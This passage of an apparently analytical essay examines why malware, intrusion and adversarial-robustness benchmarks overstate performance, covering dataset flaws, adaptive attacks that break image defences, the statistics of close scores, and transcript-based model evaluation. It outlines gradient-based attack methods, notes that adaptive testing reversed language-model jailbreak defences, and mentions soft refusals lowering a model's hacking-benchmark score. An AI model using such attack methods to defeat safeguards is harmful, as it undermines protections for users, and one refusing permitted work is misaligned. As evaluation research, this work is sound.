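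The other cause is that programs behave differently in different environments. In one sandbox's training data, a file name linked to the music app Spotify appeared in the recordings of 3% of programs, all of them malicious. On users' machines it appeared for 0.2% of programs, none of them malicious. Some malware also stops early when it detects a sandbox, so detectors learn to treat short recordings as suspicious. On users' machines, short recordings are no more likely to come from malware than long ones.

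Kaya and colleagues attribute most of the loss to the mix of malware. This is right for detectors trained on data from users' machines, where the mix accounts for 30 of the 44 lost points. For detectors trained on sandbox data, it accounts for only 30 of 77, and the change of environment probably matters more.

The 52% catch rate applies only to the behavioural detector, an antivirus product's last line of defence, so the product as a whole can catch more. If the earlier checks stopped 95% of malware and the behavioural detector caught 52% of the rest, the product would stop 97.6% in total.

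### Other collections of Windows malware

Detectors that examine a file without running it can fail in the same way. Vieira, Vitorino and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Learning Transferability for Malware Detection*, trained models on EMBER2018 and BODMAS, a collection of Windows files from 2019 and 2020. The researchers, from the Polytechnic of Porto, then tested the models on four other collections that describe files by the same set of numbers. TRITIUM contains ordinary threats from 2022, INFERNO has malware built with the tools of professional security testers, and ERMDS has files from 2022 whose makers disguised their contents. The table follows the LightGBM model that did best on files held back from the training collections:

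| Tested on | ROC AUC | Caught at 1% false alarms | Caught at 0.1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| EMBER2018 and BODMAS | 0.998 | 97.5% | 91.3% |
| TRITIUM | 0.998 | 96.3% | 81.1% |
| INFERNO | 0.977 | 86.5% | 81.9% |
| SOREL-20M | 0.949 | 35.5% | 14.8% |
| ERMDS | 0.550 | 9.4% | 3.0% |

The poor result on ERMDS is unsurprising, because the training data contained few disguised files of that kind. The drop on SOREL-20M is harder to explain, since LightGBM reaches a ROC AUC of 0.998 there when it trains on SOREL-20M itself. Vieira and colleagues attribute the drop to differences in both source and time, but newer malware cannot be the reason, because SOREL-20M's files date from 2017 to April 2019 and none are newer than the training data. The collections may differ in how their makers chose or labelled files.

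The ERMDS result is much worse than its F1 of 0.837 suggests, because the model ranked the files almost at random. According to the paper, 30,229 ERMDS files are malicious and 76,662 are harmless, but a nearly random ranking could not produce so high an F1 on that mix. The two counts are probably swapped, in which case a program that flagged every file would have an F1 of 0.835.

Adding more varied training data did not solve the problem. When Vieira and colleagues included ERMDS in the training set, the LightGBM model caught 96.9% of the malware in its own test set at a 1% false-alarm rate, but its catch rate on SOREL-20M fell from 35.5% to 6.0%.

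### Six design flaws in intrusion datasets

The makers of an intrusion dataset decide which machines to connect, which attacks to stage and how to imitate ordinary users, and each decision can leave a gap. At the EuroS&P security conference in 2024, Flood, Engelen and colleagues, in *Bad Design Smells in Benchmark NIDS Datasets*, reported on seven widely used datasets ("NIDS" stands for network intrusion detection systems). They found six kinds of flaw:

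| Flaw | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Poor diversity | Attacks of one type are nearly identical | All denial-of-service attacks in CIC-IDS2017 hit the same web page |
| Highly dependent features | A value unrelated to the attack gives it away | In UNSW-NB15, the protocol and a packet's "time to live" separate attacks from normal traffic with 98% accuracy |
| Unclear ground truth | Background traffic has an attack label | The "Generic" attacks in UNSW-NB15 are mostly look-ups of internet addresses |
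| Wrong labels | The label contradicts what happened | CIC-IDS2018 labels whole stages of an infiltration as harmless |
| Traffic collapse | The attack failed and left only trivial traffic | Password-guessing attacks in CIC-IDS2018 hit a closed port |
| Artificial diversity | Network faults make identical attacks look different | Machines in Bot-IoT re-sent more than 34% of packets, against a usual maximum of about 3% |

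Flood and colleagues found these flaws by examining more than 65 attack types by hand. They grouped the connections of each type by destination port and by the number of bytes sent in each direction. From each group they took an example, found it in the raw network recording and answered a fixed list of questions about it, such as whether the label was right and whether the attack had worked. They rated an attack type's diversity as poor if one group held more than a quarter of its connections.

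Flood and colleagues also wrote quick automatic checks. One trains a classifier on a single feature at a time, another looks for connections whose nearest neighbours have a different label, and a third measures how similar random pairs of connections are. These checks raised alarms about three times as often on the intrusion datasets as on a collection of mostly real data from other fields. But the check for background traffic, which relied on a list of ports, produced about 20% false alarms on CTU-13, the dataset they had kept aside to test their method.

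One of the single-feature results helps explain why detectors fail on other datasets. In CIC-IDS2018, the initial window size, a TCP connection setting, was enough to identify DoS Hulk floods almost perfectly. CIC-IDS2017 contains floods from the same tool, but a classifier using that feature recognised none of them.

Many papers depend on these datasets. By March 2024, the paper that introduced the two CIC datasets had 3,264 citations, and the paper that introduced UNSW-NB15 had 2,817. Flood and colleagues reviewed 38 papers from 2015 to 2023, most of them from leading conferences, that used at least one of the seven datasets. Almost all used mislabelled or unclear data, and only a few showed any sign that the researchers had looked at the raw traffic.

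Flood and colleagues also examined four papers closely. LUCID, a neural network for detecting flooding attacks, uses 100 input values per connection and scored an F1 of 0.997 on CIC-IDS2017. A random forest using three values matched it. CADE, which looks for attacks of a type absent from its training data, included the time of each connection in its inputs. Each attack in CIC-IDS2018 took place within a short period, so the time could help identify it. Without the time, and with corrected data, CADE's F1 on password-guessing attacks fell from 0.87 to 0. It still scored above 0.99 on the other two attacks, so Flood and colleagues go too far when they say that performance fell severely in every setting but the original one.

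### Intrusion detectors on other networks

Campos measured how much of a score survives as the test moves further from the training data. CIC-IDS2017 and CIC-IDS2018 share most of their attack tools but come from different networks. In some tests Campos held out a whole attack, or a whole day when the dataset did not separate the attacks. The table gives F1 scores for telling attacks from normal traffic, with the best setting of each model in the held-out tests:

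| Trained on | Tested on | Random forest | XGBoost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random 70% of CIC-IDS2017 | The other 30% | 0.997 | – |
| CIC-IDS2017 without one attack | The held-out attack | 0.519 | 0.596 |
| Corrected CIC-IDS2017 without one attack | The held-out attack | 0.905 | 0.949 |
| CIC-IDS2018 without one attack | The held-out attack | 0.767 | 0.580 |
| CIC-IDS2017 | CIC-IDS2018 | 0.776 | 0.381 |
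| CIC-IDS2018 | CIC-IDS2017 | 0.459 | 0.274 |

Most of the random forest's drop from 0.997 came from testing it on an unfamiliar attack, even on the same network. Changing the network as well lowered its score little further. It did about as well on CIC-IDS2018 after training on the older dataset as after training on the other attacks in CIC-IDS2018. XGBoost, which, like LightGBM, builds many small decision trees, lost more when the network changed.

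Scores rose back above 0.9 on the corrected dataset, which has repaired labels and connection records. Errors in the original CIC-IDS2017 therefore caused much of the failure on held-out attacks, although the correction also removed attacks that had not worked, which may have made the test easier. Campos ran the tests between networks only on the original versions, so those tests may overstate how badly detectors transfer.

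Hakim, Uddin and Anich (2026), in *Cross-Domain Generalization Failure in Lightweight Intrusion Detection Models for IIoT Networks*, tested intrusion detectors small enough to run on industrial equipment. They trained four on Edge-IIoTset and tried them, without retraining, on two other datasets. All four had an F1 of 0.97 on Edge-IIoTset, but they scored 0.18 to 0.28 on Gotham, a network of 104 connected devices, and 0.09 to 0.13 on WUSTL-IIoT-2021, which comes from an industrial control system. Given the share of attacks in each test, a program that flagged everything would score about 0.19 on Gotham and 0.14 on WUSTL-IIoT-2021. None of the four beat that on WUSTL-IIoT-2021, and only two clearly did on Gotham.

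The detectors had learned to associate a missing destination port with attacks, a pattern that did not carry over to the other datasets. In Edge-IIoTset, 40.5% of the attack traffic had no destination port, compared with 0.42% in Gotham and 0.09% in WUSTL-IIoT-2021. The experiment may exaggerate the loss somewhat, because the three datasets had so little in common that Hakim and colleagues had to reduce each record to 16 yes-or-no values, four of which were missing from WUSTL-IIoT-2021. But ports do not explain all of the loss. Hakim and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Bilal and colleagues that left ports out and still found losses of up to 30 points between industrial datasets.

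### Concept drift over weeks and years

Because data change over time (concept drift), a dataset can be narrow in time as well as in place. Ceschin and colleagues cite estimates that 68% of the phishing emails Gmail blocks differ from one day to the next, and that 30% of the Windows malware released each day may belong to unknown families.

EMBER2024 suggests that a few weeks make little difference. Its test files are one to twelve weeks newer than the newest training file, and the baseline still ranks them almost perfectly. Joyce and colleagues conclude that their features withstand short periods of drift. They infer this from the high score, without comparing early weeks with later ones, so they could have missed a small decline.

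The baseline's PR AUC was 0.997 on the full test set but 0.899 when the only malware came from families absent from the training set and the harmless files stayed the same. The paper says that performance clearly degrades on new families, but malware made up only 0.9% of this second test instead of half, which by itself lowers PR AUC. On the challenge set, whose malware antivirus products at first missed, PR AUC was 0.572 even though malware was about twice as common as in the new-family test. New families are apparently much easier for the baseline to detect than the challenge malware.

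Detectors' performance can fall sharply over longer periods. Both Android detectors in the two-year test by Pendlebury and colleagues declined badly, and Kaya and colleagues cite earlier malware research in which performance fell by more than 50% in two years. The Porto results are a partial exception. TRITIUM's files are at least 15 months newer than anything in the training data, but at 1% false alarms the model caught almost as large a share of them as of the familiar files. At 0.1% false alarms, the share it missed more than doubled, from 9% to 19%. The time gap alone therefore does not predict how much a detector will lose, and a lenient threshold can hide a decline that appears at a stricter one.

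### Is the benchmark at fault?

One can reply that no dataset could represent every network. A factory and a hospital have different machines and use them differently, so it seems unreasonable to expect a detector trained in one to work in the other. On this view, a benchmark only has to compare methods under equal conditions, and whoever installs a detector without training it on local data is at fault.

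Flood and colleagues complain that researchers rarely say what a detector should generalise to, such as new attacks or new networks. They also consider the flawed datasets good enough for some purposes, such as research on hidden communication channels. Detectors trained on realistic data can also fail elsewhere, which doesn't necessarily mean that the data is flawed. On their project website, Kaya and colleagues list a detector trained on users' machines that caught 51.8% of the malware there but only 10.0% and 19.6% in the two sandboxes.

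The reply doesn't work as a defense of CIC-IDS2017, however. In Campos's tests, detectors lost much of their score on held-out attacks from the same network, and correcting the dataset restored most of it. An operator who trained a detector on local data would not have caused that failure and could not have prevented it.

Training on local data also doesn't reliably fix the problem. Hakim and colleagues trained their four detectors on some of the labelled records from Gotham and tested them on the rest. With 14,805 records, the decision tree's F1 rose from 0.17 to 0.64. One neural network reached 0.59 with 2,961 records but fell to 0.43 with 14,805, another barely improved, and the last did not improve. Kaya and colleagues' detectors still missed about half the malware after training on the right kind of recordings. Operators would also need labelled examples of attacks on their own network,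 which most of them probably don't have.

If operators are expected to adapt a detector, researchers can test how well it adapts. Hakim and colleagues did this by giving each of four detectors the same records from a second network and scoring it on that network. All four had F1 scores of 0.971 or 0.972 on the original dataset.

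## What does a perfect score mean when the benchmark tests a defence?

The malware in EMBER2024 stays the same however good the detector is. A benchmark for a defence includes an attacker, so the score also depends on how good that attacker is. A defence may score 100% because it stops every possible attack, because the test contains only weak attacks, or because the defence's designers knew the attacks in advance.

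Image classifiers are the best-studied case. An adversarial example is an image that an attacker has changed so slightly that it looks the same to a person, but the classifier now mislabels it. Benchmarks limit how much the attacker can change each image. On CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs in ten classes such as cats and ships, the usual limit is 8 steps on the 0-to-255 scale of each colour value. Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a classifier labels correctly no matter which permitted change the attacker makes.

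Researchers cannot check every permitted version of an image. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, and even in whole steps the number of permitted versions has nearly 3,800 digits. Researchers instead run attack programs and count the images that still get the right label. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) point out in *RobustBench* that this count gives only an upper bound on robust accuracy, because an image counts as correct whether it has no adversarial example or the attack missed one. Mathematical proofs can supply a lower bound, but it is often far too low.

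### Nine defences from one conference

Most attacks rely on the gradient, which shows how the classifier's error would change with each pixel. The attacker moves every pixel a little in the direction that increases the error, trims any change that exceeds the limit, and repeats. A defence can make this search fail without removing the adversarial examples. For example, if it rounds the pixel values before classification, a tiny change usually has no effect, so the gradient is zero. If it adds random noise, the gradient is different each time the attacker computes it.

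Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences from that year's ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. The papers argued that their defences were robust even against an attacker who knew everything about the classifier. Seven of the nine depended on unusable gradients. Athalye and colleagues approximated the missing gradients and averaged out the noise, which broke six of the seven completely and one partially. Accuracy under attack was 0% for four of them, 5% and 9% for two others, and 55% for the partially broken one. (Some of the papers combined their technique with another defence, and these figures are for the technique alone.)

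The other two defences used adversarial training, in which the classifier learns from adversarial examples with their correct labels. The better-known version kept an accuracy of 47% on CIFAR-10, which was lower than the other papers claimed, but the result held up.

Athalye and colleagues also list signs that a test is too weak. If the attacker may change an image without limit, accuracy should fall to zero, because the attacker can replace the image. If it doesn't, the attack is not working properly. A researcher can run this check without knowing how to build a better attack.

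An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the defence under test. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) reports that the share of new defences tested against one rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. Tramèr and colleagues still broke all thirteen recent defences they tried, using only known techniques. Many papers had reused an attack adapted to an earlier defence without changing it for the new one. Tramèr and colleagues chose the thirteen to illustrate different ideas, so the results don't give a failure rate for the whole field, but they do show that a paper can report an adaptive test and still greatly overstate how well its defence works.

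### Forty-nine models under the same attacks

Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, introduced AutoAttack, a set of four attacks that needs no tuning, to make weak tests less common. An image counts as broken if any of the four succeeds. They ran it on 49 models from recent papers. Robust accuracy was lower than the papers had reported for 48 of them, by more than 10 points for 13 models and more than 30 for 8. For the remaining model, the difference was 0.03 points.

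These are some of the CIFAR-10 results:

| Defence | Accuracy without attack | Robust accuracy in the original paper | Robust accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial interpolation training | 90.25% | 68.7% | 36.45% |
| Adversarial training with extra unlabelled images | 89.69% | 62.5% | 59.53% |
| Feature scattering | 89.98% | 60.6% | 36.64% |
| Bilateral adversarial training | 92.80% | 58.6% | 29.35% |
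| Standard adversarial training | 87.14% | 47.04% | 44.04% |
| Restricted hidden space | 89.16% | 32.32% | 0.28% |

The weak tests inflated the scores and also changed the ranking of these six defences. By the scores in the original papers, adversarial interpolation training was the best and standard adversarial training the second worst. Under AutoAttack, standard adversarial training comes second and interpolation training is 23 points behind the leader. A researcher who picked a method from the published figures would probably have built on the wrong one.

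Testing a defence with a single attack can greatly overstate its robustness. One model labelled 93.52% of the ordinary images correctly and 89.48% after the first of AutoAttack's four attacks, so it would have looked almost perfectly robust on that test alone. After the second attack, it scored 0%.

On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, six of the nine models had published scores above 90%, and the highest was 97.35%. AutoAttack lowered the top model's score to 90.85%, which put it in fifth place, and lowered another model's score from 64.25% to zero. MNIST had looked closer to saturation than it was because the attacks behind the published scores were weak.

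### The CIFAR-10 leaderboard

Croce and colleagues run a public leaderboard, RobustBench, which tests every submitted model with AutoAttack. A separate column gives the lowest robust accuracy measured with any attack, and the maintainers invite outsiders to try adaptive attacks. AutoAttack combines four attacks, one of which ignores gradients. It warns users when that attack does noticeably better than the other three, since that suggests faulty gradients. Croce and colleagues added the warning after studying a defence called k-winners-take-all. Its paper had reported 52.4% robust accuracy, but AutoAttack measured 18.5%, and repeating the gradient-free attack from 30 starting points lowered the figure to 7.4%.

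In April 2026 the leader was a model from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024). The top five were:

| Model | Year | Accuracy without attack | Under AutoAttack | Lowest known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large model by Bartoldson and colleagues | 2024 | 93.68% | 73.71% | 73.71% |
| The same model with an added step, MeanSparse | 2024 | 93.60% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
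| Smaller model by Bartoldson and colleagues | 2024 | 93.11% | 71.59% | 71.59% |
| RaWideResNet-70-16 | 2023 | 93.27% | 71.07% | 71.07% |
| WideResNet-70-16 | 2023 | 93.25% | 70.69% | 70.69% |

The best ordinary classifiers label nearly every CIFAR-10 test image correctly, so the benchmark is saturated when there is no attacker. Under attack, the best model's accuracy on the same 10,000 images is 74%, and the top five models are within about three points of each other, which is closer to stagnation than to saturation.

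The leaderboard looks more or less stagnant depending on the criterion. Akhtar and colleagues' saturation index is about 0.80 for these five models, which they would call high. But if all 10,000 images count, the gap between first and fifth place is 4.8 standard errors, so the test can still separate those two models. The gap between first and second place is only 61 images, about one standard error.

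The lack of recent progress is clearer. The top score rose from 66.56% in 2021 to 73.71% in 2024, but none of the 98 defended models on the leaderboard is from 2025 or 2026. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword*, published in June 2026, still ranks the 2024 model first. *VanillaBench* (2026) calls the leaderboard the most widely used benchmark of its kind, but researchers may be submitting fewer models to it, so the missing entries do not prove that nobody has found a better defence.

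The differences that remain are also hard to interpret. *FastAT Benchmark* (2026) points out that the entries differ in network design, training budget and use of artificial images, so a higher score need not come from a better training method. The top-ranked model was trained on 300 million artificial images, and the fifth-ranked model on 50 million.

### A ceiling near 90%

Robust accuracy is calculated on the assumption that a small change never alters what an image shows. Bartoldson and colleagues tested this assumption on the 2,629 images that their best model got wrong under AutoAttack. Three members of the research team labelled the altered versions and, on average, also got about 36% of them wrong. If they had been right on the 7,371 images that the model classified correctly, they would have scored 90.46% overall.

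Some of the altered images were too unclear to recognise, and others clearly showed the wrong thing, such as a horse that now looked like another animal. Bartoldson and colleagues judged 727 of the 2,629 invalid. An image counted as valid if at least two of four raters (the three people and GPT-4) labelled it correctly, or if one person did so with high confidence. Without the invalid images, the model's score rises to 79.49% and the estimate for people to 96.46%.

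The second pair of figures is less reliable than the 90.46%. People are bound to do well once researchers have removed the images that people got wrong. Bartoldson and colleagues also looked for invalid images only among the model's failures, so removing them could only raise its score. Attacks produce different images for each model, so another model would need its own screening before anyone could compare the two.

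The 90.46% estimate is also uncertain. It comes from only three raters on one team, and it is probably too high because it assumes they would get all the other images right. The attack was also designed to fool the network, and one designed to fool people might lower their scores further. Still, Bartoldson and colleagues reached a similar figure by a different method. They trained models of many sizes on different amounts of data and fitted curves to the results. The curves predicted that robust accuracy would level off near 90% even with unlimited computing power.

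If the ceiling is about 90%, the best model is some 17 points below it, rather than 26 points below a perfect score. Reaching the ceiling with present methods would be impractical, since Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that it would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 high-end chips. Their best model took more than 10²¹ operations.

### Renewing the attacker

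Even a strong fixed set of attacks can rank defences wrongly. MeanSparse scored 75.28% under AutoAttack, which would have put it first on the leaderboard. An attack adapted to it lowered the score to 73.10%, below that of the same model without MeanSparse. Another model on the leaderboard fell from 71.28% to 64.20% when testers added adversarial examples made for a related model.

The same thing happens with language models. Many defences block almost every request on fixed lists of harmful requests, but *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) found that adaptive testing reversed many of these results.

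The maintainers of a defence benchmark therefore have to update its attacks to keep it informative, even if the test images stay the same. Robust accuracy is the lowest figure that attackers have reached so far, and later attacks can only lower it. If the score stops falling as attacks improve, that is good evidence that the measured robustness is real. Standard adversarial training scored about 47% in 2018 and 44.04% under AutoAttack in 2020, and its lowest known score on RobustBench was still 44.04% in April 2026.

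However, custom-made attacks make results harder to compare. If an expert spends a month attacking one defence and a student spends an afternoon attacking another, the second may look better only because its attacker was less skilled and had less time. Tramèr and colleagues partly accept this objection. No single strategy would have broken all thirteen defences they examined, and they concluded that adaptive attacks cannot be automated. RobustML, an earlier project, relied entirely on attacks submitted by volunteers, and Croce and colleagues say it received too few to give an overview of the field.

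RobustBench deals with the problem by testing every model with AutoAttack and then adding whatever adaptive results exist. AutoAttack's results are easy to reproduce. In four repeated runs on one CIFAR-10 model, the score varied by about 0.02 points, and a run took just under 12 hours on a single graphics processor. However, the leaderboard excludes defences that AutoAttack cannot test reliably, such as those that use randomness, and Croce and colleagues acknowledge that this could discourage research on them. The adaptive results also remain uneven, because some models attract more attackers than others.

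A successful attack is easier to reproduce than the objection suggests, because anyone with the classifier and the altered image can check that the label is wrong and that the change is within the limit, however long the attacker took to find it. Tramèr and colleagues published their code and contacted the makers of all thirteen defences. One group did not reply, and the rest agreed that the attacks worked. Failed attacks are hard to compare, and a defence's good score depends on them.

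This reply works less well for commercial language models. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) note in *Position* that companies update these models without notice, so a result may be impossible to repeat a few months later. Researchers also have no agreed limit like the 8 colour steps, and whether an answer is harmful is partly a matter of judgement. Rando and colleagues recommend narrow, well-defined problems for scientific work, even though a real attacker would not respect their limits. They also discuss the opposite view, that the field is finally working on real security problems and should accept that these are harder to measure. Both kinds of test seem necessary, since a defence that fails a narrow test is unlikely to stop an attacker without limits, and one that passes may still fail in practice.

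Automation could reduce the differences in effort between testers. *AutoAdvExBench* (2025) measures how well AI systems can attack published image defences on their own. It marks a defence when at least one system cuts its accuracy to less than half of what it scores without an attack. In the published results, the systems did this to some defences but not others. Current AI systems are much stronger than those tested in early 2025, so the claim that adaptive attacks cannot be automated may already be out of date.

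## What does a saturated benchmark stop telling us, and what can it still tell us?

Suppose two detectors are tested on the same 10,000 items, and one gets 99.0% right and the other 99.2%. The first makes 100 mistakes and the second makes 80, but a different 10,000 items from the same source would have produced somewhat different counts. The standard error of the gap is √(0.990 × 0.010/10,000 + 0.992 × 0.008/10,000), or 0.134 percentage points. (This formula uses the full number of items, whereas the saturation index uses its square root.) The gap of 0.2 points is 1.5 standard errors, below the usual significance threshold of 1.96.

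The same gap would reach 1.96 standard errors on a test of about 17,100 items, but that is still too few for a reliable comparison. If the second detector really is 0.2 points better, the measured gap will come out below 0.2 about half the time, and the result will again fall short. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a formula for the number of items a test needs:

n = (z₁ + z₂)² × v / δ²

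Here δ is the gap to detect, and v is the variance of the difference between the two scores on a single item, which is 0.0178 in this example. z₁ is 1.96 for the usual criterion, and z₂ is 0.84 for an 80% chance of meeting it. This gives about 35,000 items. Telling 99.0% from 99.1% would take about 148,000, because halving the gap roughly quadruples the number needed.

### Comparing detectors item by item

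These figures treat the two scores as if they came from separate samples. In fact both detectors labelled the same items, and an item that both got right, or both got wrong, cannot show which is better. Only the items on which they differ matter. If the two detectors share 60 of their mistakes, the first is alone in being wrong on 40 items and the second on 20. Chance would rarely split 60 items so unevenly. The more mistakes they share, the fewer items the test needs:

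| Mistakes both make | Items on which they differ | Gap in standard errors | Items needed to reach 1.96 | Items needed for an 80% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 1 (unrelated mistakes) | 178 | 1.5 | 17,100 | 35,000 |
| 40 | 100 | 2.0 | 9,600 | 19,600 |
| 60 | 60 | 2.6 | 5,800 | 11,800 |
| 80 | 20 | 4.5 | 1,900 | 3,900 |

The paired comparison works because it removes the luck the detectors share. If the test happens to contain many disguised files, both detectors score lower and the gap between them barely changes.

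Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, measured this effect on more than 100,000 pairs of language models. For most tests, a paired comparison had about half the variance of an unpaired one, so it needs about half as many items. In the example, that is about 8,600 items, somewhat fewer than in the row with 40 shared mistakes. Two malware detectors that use the same features may well share more mistakes. Finding out how many they share requires each system's answer to each item, not just two published percentages, and Wang asks leaderboard operators to release those answers.

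Small tests remain a problem even with pairing. *PolyRoute* (2026), a language benchmark with 322 test items, uses a stricter 1% criterion and gives the smallest gap a paired comparison can reliably detect as 3.42 × √(d/n), where d is the share of items on which the systems differ and n is the number of items. For two hacking agents that differ on 10 of Cybench's 40 tasks, that gap is 27 points, or about 11 tasks, which is more than the number on which they differ. The formula is rough for so few tasks, and a 10–0 split would still be convincing, but a much closer one would not.

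Items that resemble each other also make a test less informative than its size suggests. In Miller's example of a reading test with several questions on each passage, the true standard error was three times what the ordinary formula gave. Malware datasets have the same problem because files in one family share code, so a detector that misses one will often miss the others. Twelve families account for a third of the malicious files in EMBER2024. A test drawn from a few large families might therefore need several times the 35,000 items in the earlier example.

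### What a small gap is worth in use

A difference between two detectors can matter to their users even when it is too small to measure on the benchmark. If a company scanned a million files, 1,000 of them malicious, EMBER2024's baseline at a 1% false positive rate would catch about 945 of the malicious files and raise 9,990 false alarms, so under 9% of the alarms would be real.

Suppose a second detector catches just as much malware but wrongly flags only 0.8% of harmless files. The company's analysts get about 2,000 fewer false alarms. On EMBER2024's test set, where half the files are malicious, the same improvement raises accuracy by 0.1 points, from 96.7% to 96.8%. Patel, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Small Effect Sizes in Malware Detection?*, point out that antivirus companies care about changes of 0.1% because their products run on hundreds of millions of machines. If each of 100 million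 machines met one new harmless file a day, a change of 0.1 points in the false positive rate would add or remove 100,000 false alarms a day.

A near-perfect ROC AUC hides such differences almost completely. It averages the catch rate over all false positive rates from 0% to 100%. Joyce and colleagues say many real uses fall below 0.1%, which is only a thousandth of that range. If two detectors differ only there, with one catching 90% of malware throughout and the other 50%, their ROC AUCs differ by 0.0004. The two ROC AUCs that Joyce and colleagues report for their baseline differ by five times as much.

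Measuring the false positive rate directly takes a very large test set. To show that a new detector has cut false alarms by a tenth, from 1 in 1,000 harmless files to 0.9 in 1,000, Miller's formula gives about 1.5 million harmless files without pairing. This agrees fairly well with Harang and Rudd, who found three to four million files of both kinds sufficient. Patel and colleagues cite Harang and Rudd for a figure of over 30 million, but that paper gives the lower number. The higher figure would suit a stricter requirement, since at one false alarm in 10,000 the same calculation gives about 15 million harmless files. EMBER2024's test set has 303,000 harmless files and SOREL-20M's has 2.8 million.

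### Effects on research

If 20 teams each build a detector with a true accuracy of 99.0%, and the detectors' mistakes are unrelated, the best score on a test of 10,000 items will typically be about 99.19%, purely by luck. The winning team can report a gain of nearly 0.2 points over the average competitor, and the next team has to beat 99.19%. If the detectors share many of their mistakes, the scores spread less, but their order is still due to chance.

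Miller describes a "highest number is best" habit in language model testing, where papers print the top score in bold without checking whether the lead could be chance. Research on intrusion detection has a similar habit. *SoK* (2023), a review of machine learning in that field, reports that many papers mainly aim to show that a new method outperforms earlier ones, and often overlook what using it in a real system would require. Campos reports that many studies also leave out how the researchers prepared the data, built the model or split the dataset. When two methods are 0.2 points apart, any of these choices could account for the gap.

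Reporting a ranking honestly is not difficult. *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (2026), which covers the task of picking the right meaning of an ambiguous word, resamples its 4,861 test items many times and reports the range of positions each system could occupy. It then treats the top systems as a group that the test cannot separate.

Statistical tests can also be too strict. *When +1% Is Not Enough* (2025) looked at improvements of about 0.5 to 2 points, training each version three times from different random starting points. Unpaired tests gave small p-values, some below 0.01, but a paired permutation test gave about 0.24 every time. The paper takes this as a reason not to announce small gains. But if the permutation test works in the usual way, by flipping the signs of the three differences, three runs allow only eight arrangements, too few for the two-sided p-value to fall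 below about 0.25 however large the gain. Harang and Rudd trained each of their baselines five times and advise others to examine the variation between runs as well.

The more serious problem is that researchers keep working on a task that leaves no room for improvement. Catillo and colleagues, who criticize needlessly complex intrusion detectors, also cite evidence that the denial-of-service attacks in CICIDS2017 and several other datasets have little effect on a properly configured web server. Many researchers therefore report detecting nearly 100% of attacks that would have done little harm. Some even use CICIDS2017's office traffic to evaluate detectors for 5G networks or household devices.

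It is hard to tell how much effort saturated benchmarks waste, but the history of EMBER suggests that a saturated dataset can still be useful. Its first version was nearly saturated on release, yet more than 600 papers have cited it. Joyce and colleagues sorted citing papers by topic with the help of GPT-4o. About 36% dealt with defence, which includes detecting malware, while 19% presented other datasets and 18% studied attacks on security systems that use machine learning. Only 7% proposed new model designs or learning algorithms. Citations don't show that researchers used the data well, or at all, but most of these papers were probably not trying to make tiny improvements in EMBER scores.

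### What the benchmark can still do

A saturated benchmark is still good for detecting faults. If a detector normally scores 99% and a new version scores 95%, a test of 1,000 items shows the difference at more than five standard errors, so a company can run it after every change. The test needs harmless as well as malicious items. When Patel and colleagues tracked the training of MalConvGCT, a neural network that reads a file's raw bytes, its recall jumped twice because the network had started to call every file malware, so recall alone would have made the broken versions look like the best ones.

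A saturated benchmark can also rank systems that still score far below the ceiling. On an ordinary random split of Windows files, Patel and colleagues measured accuracies of 91.14% for MalConv, 93.29% for its successor MalConvGCT, 94.87% for a method that counts short byte sequences, and 99.64% for XGBoost with EMBER's features. With 40,000 test files, the size they used for their own splits, the smallest of these gaps would be more than nine standard errors. The task is saturated for XGBoost, but it is still a useful test for detectors that need no hand-designed features. Similarly, a small model for a phone or a router may score far below the ceiling that larger models have reached.

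For strong systems, a saturated benchmark becomes a minimum requirement. If a new malware detector did much worse on EMBER2024 than the benchmark's untuned baseline, most people would want an explanation. Passing is weak evidence because the baseline passes too, so a failure is more informative, though it doesn't always mean low ability. Soft refusals like those Meta noticed on Cybench can lower a model's score, and a detector tuned for disguised malware might reasonably give up some accuracy on ordinary files.

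Finally, a score near the ceiling can be evidence that systems have mastered a task, but only if the items represent the task, the labels are right, and the systems did not get the answers through leakage or cheating. The score is also evidence only about the kinds of items it covers. Near-perfect detection of the Smurf and Neptune floods in KDD Cup 99 is good evidence that detectors can recognise floods of that kind, but it is no evidence about remote-to-local attacks.

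Even a perfect score leaves some uncertainty about a model's failure rate. A model that solves all 35 of its Cybench tasks could fail up to 8% of similar tasks, at the 95% confidence level. A model that makes no mistakes on 10,000 items could fail up to 0.03%, at the same confidence level. A large saturated test can therefore support a strong claim that a model has mastered a narrow task. Cybench is much broader, but it has too few tasks to support as strong a claim.

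### Judging models by how they solved easy tasks

Scoring a solved task as right or wrong discards most of the information about how the model solved it. Wang notes that tests of language models usually produce a single bit per question after a great deal of work, while a job interviewer learns a lot from how a candidate solves a problem. A hacking agent's transcript, which records its reasoning, messages and tool calls, may run to many pages. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation*, the October 2026 study, compared such transcripts to test whether they can reveal a model's ability when its scores cannot.

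The researchers simulated saturation with older models and benchmarks in science, mathematics, coding and hacking. For hacking, they used 39 Cybench tasks and 78 tasks from InterCode, an easier capture-the-flag collection. They grouped models by the half-year in which they were released and used each group of seven or eight as reference models to predict the abilities of the next eight. The main results cover 16 models from late 2025 and early 2026.

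For each half-year, they split the tasks into saturated ones, which the three strongest reference models had all solved, and harder ones. They measured each model's true ability on the harder tasks with item response theory, a statistical method that estimates task difficulty and model ability together. The prediction methods used only transcripts of the model's successes on saturated tasks, from a sample of up to 100 tasks.

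The best method, pairwise judging, shows a language model two correct solutions to the same task and asks which came from the more capable model. The judge sees each pair in both orders, because judges can favour whichever solution comes first. The researchers then turn its choices into an estimate of ability:

1. Count how often the judge preferred model m to reference model r: w times out of n.
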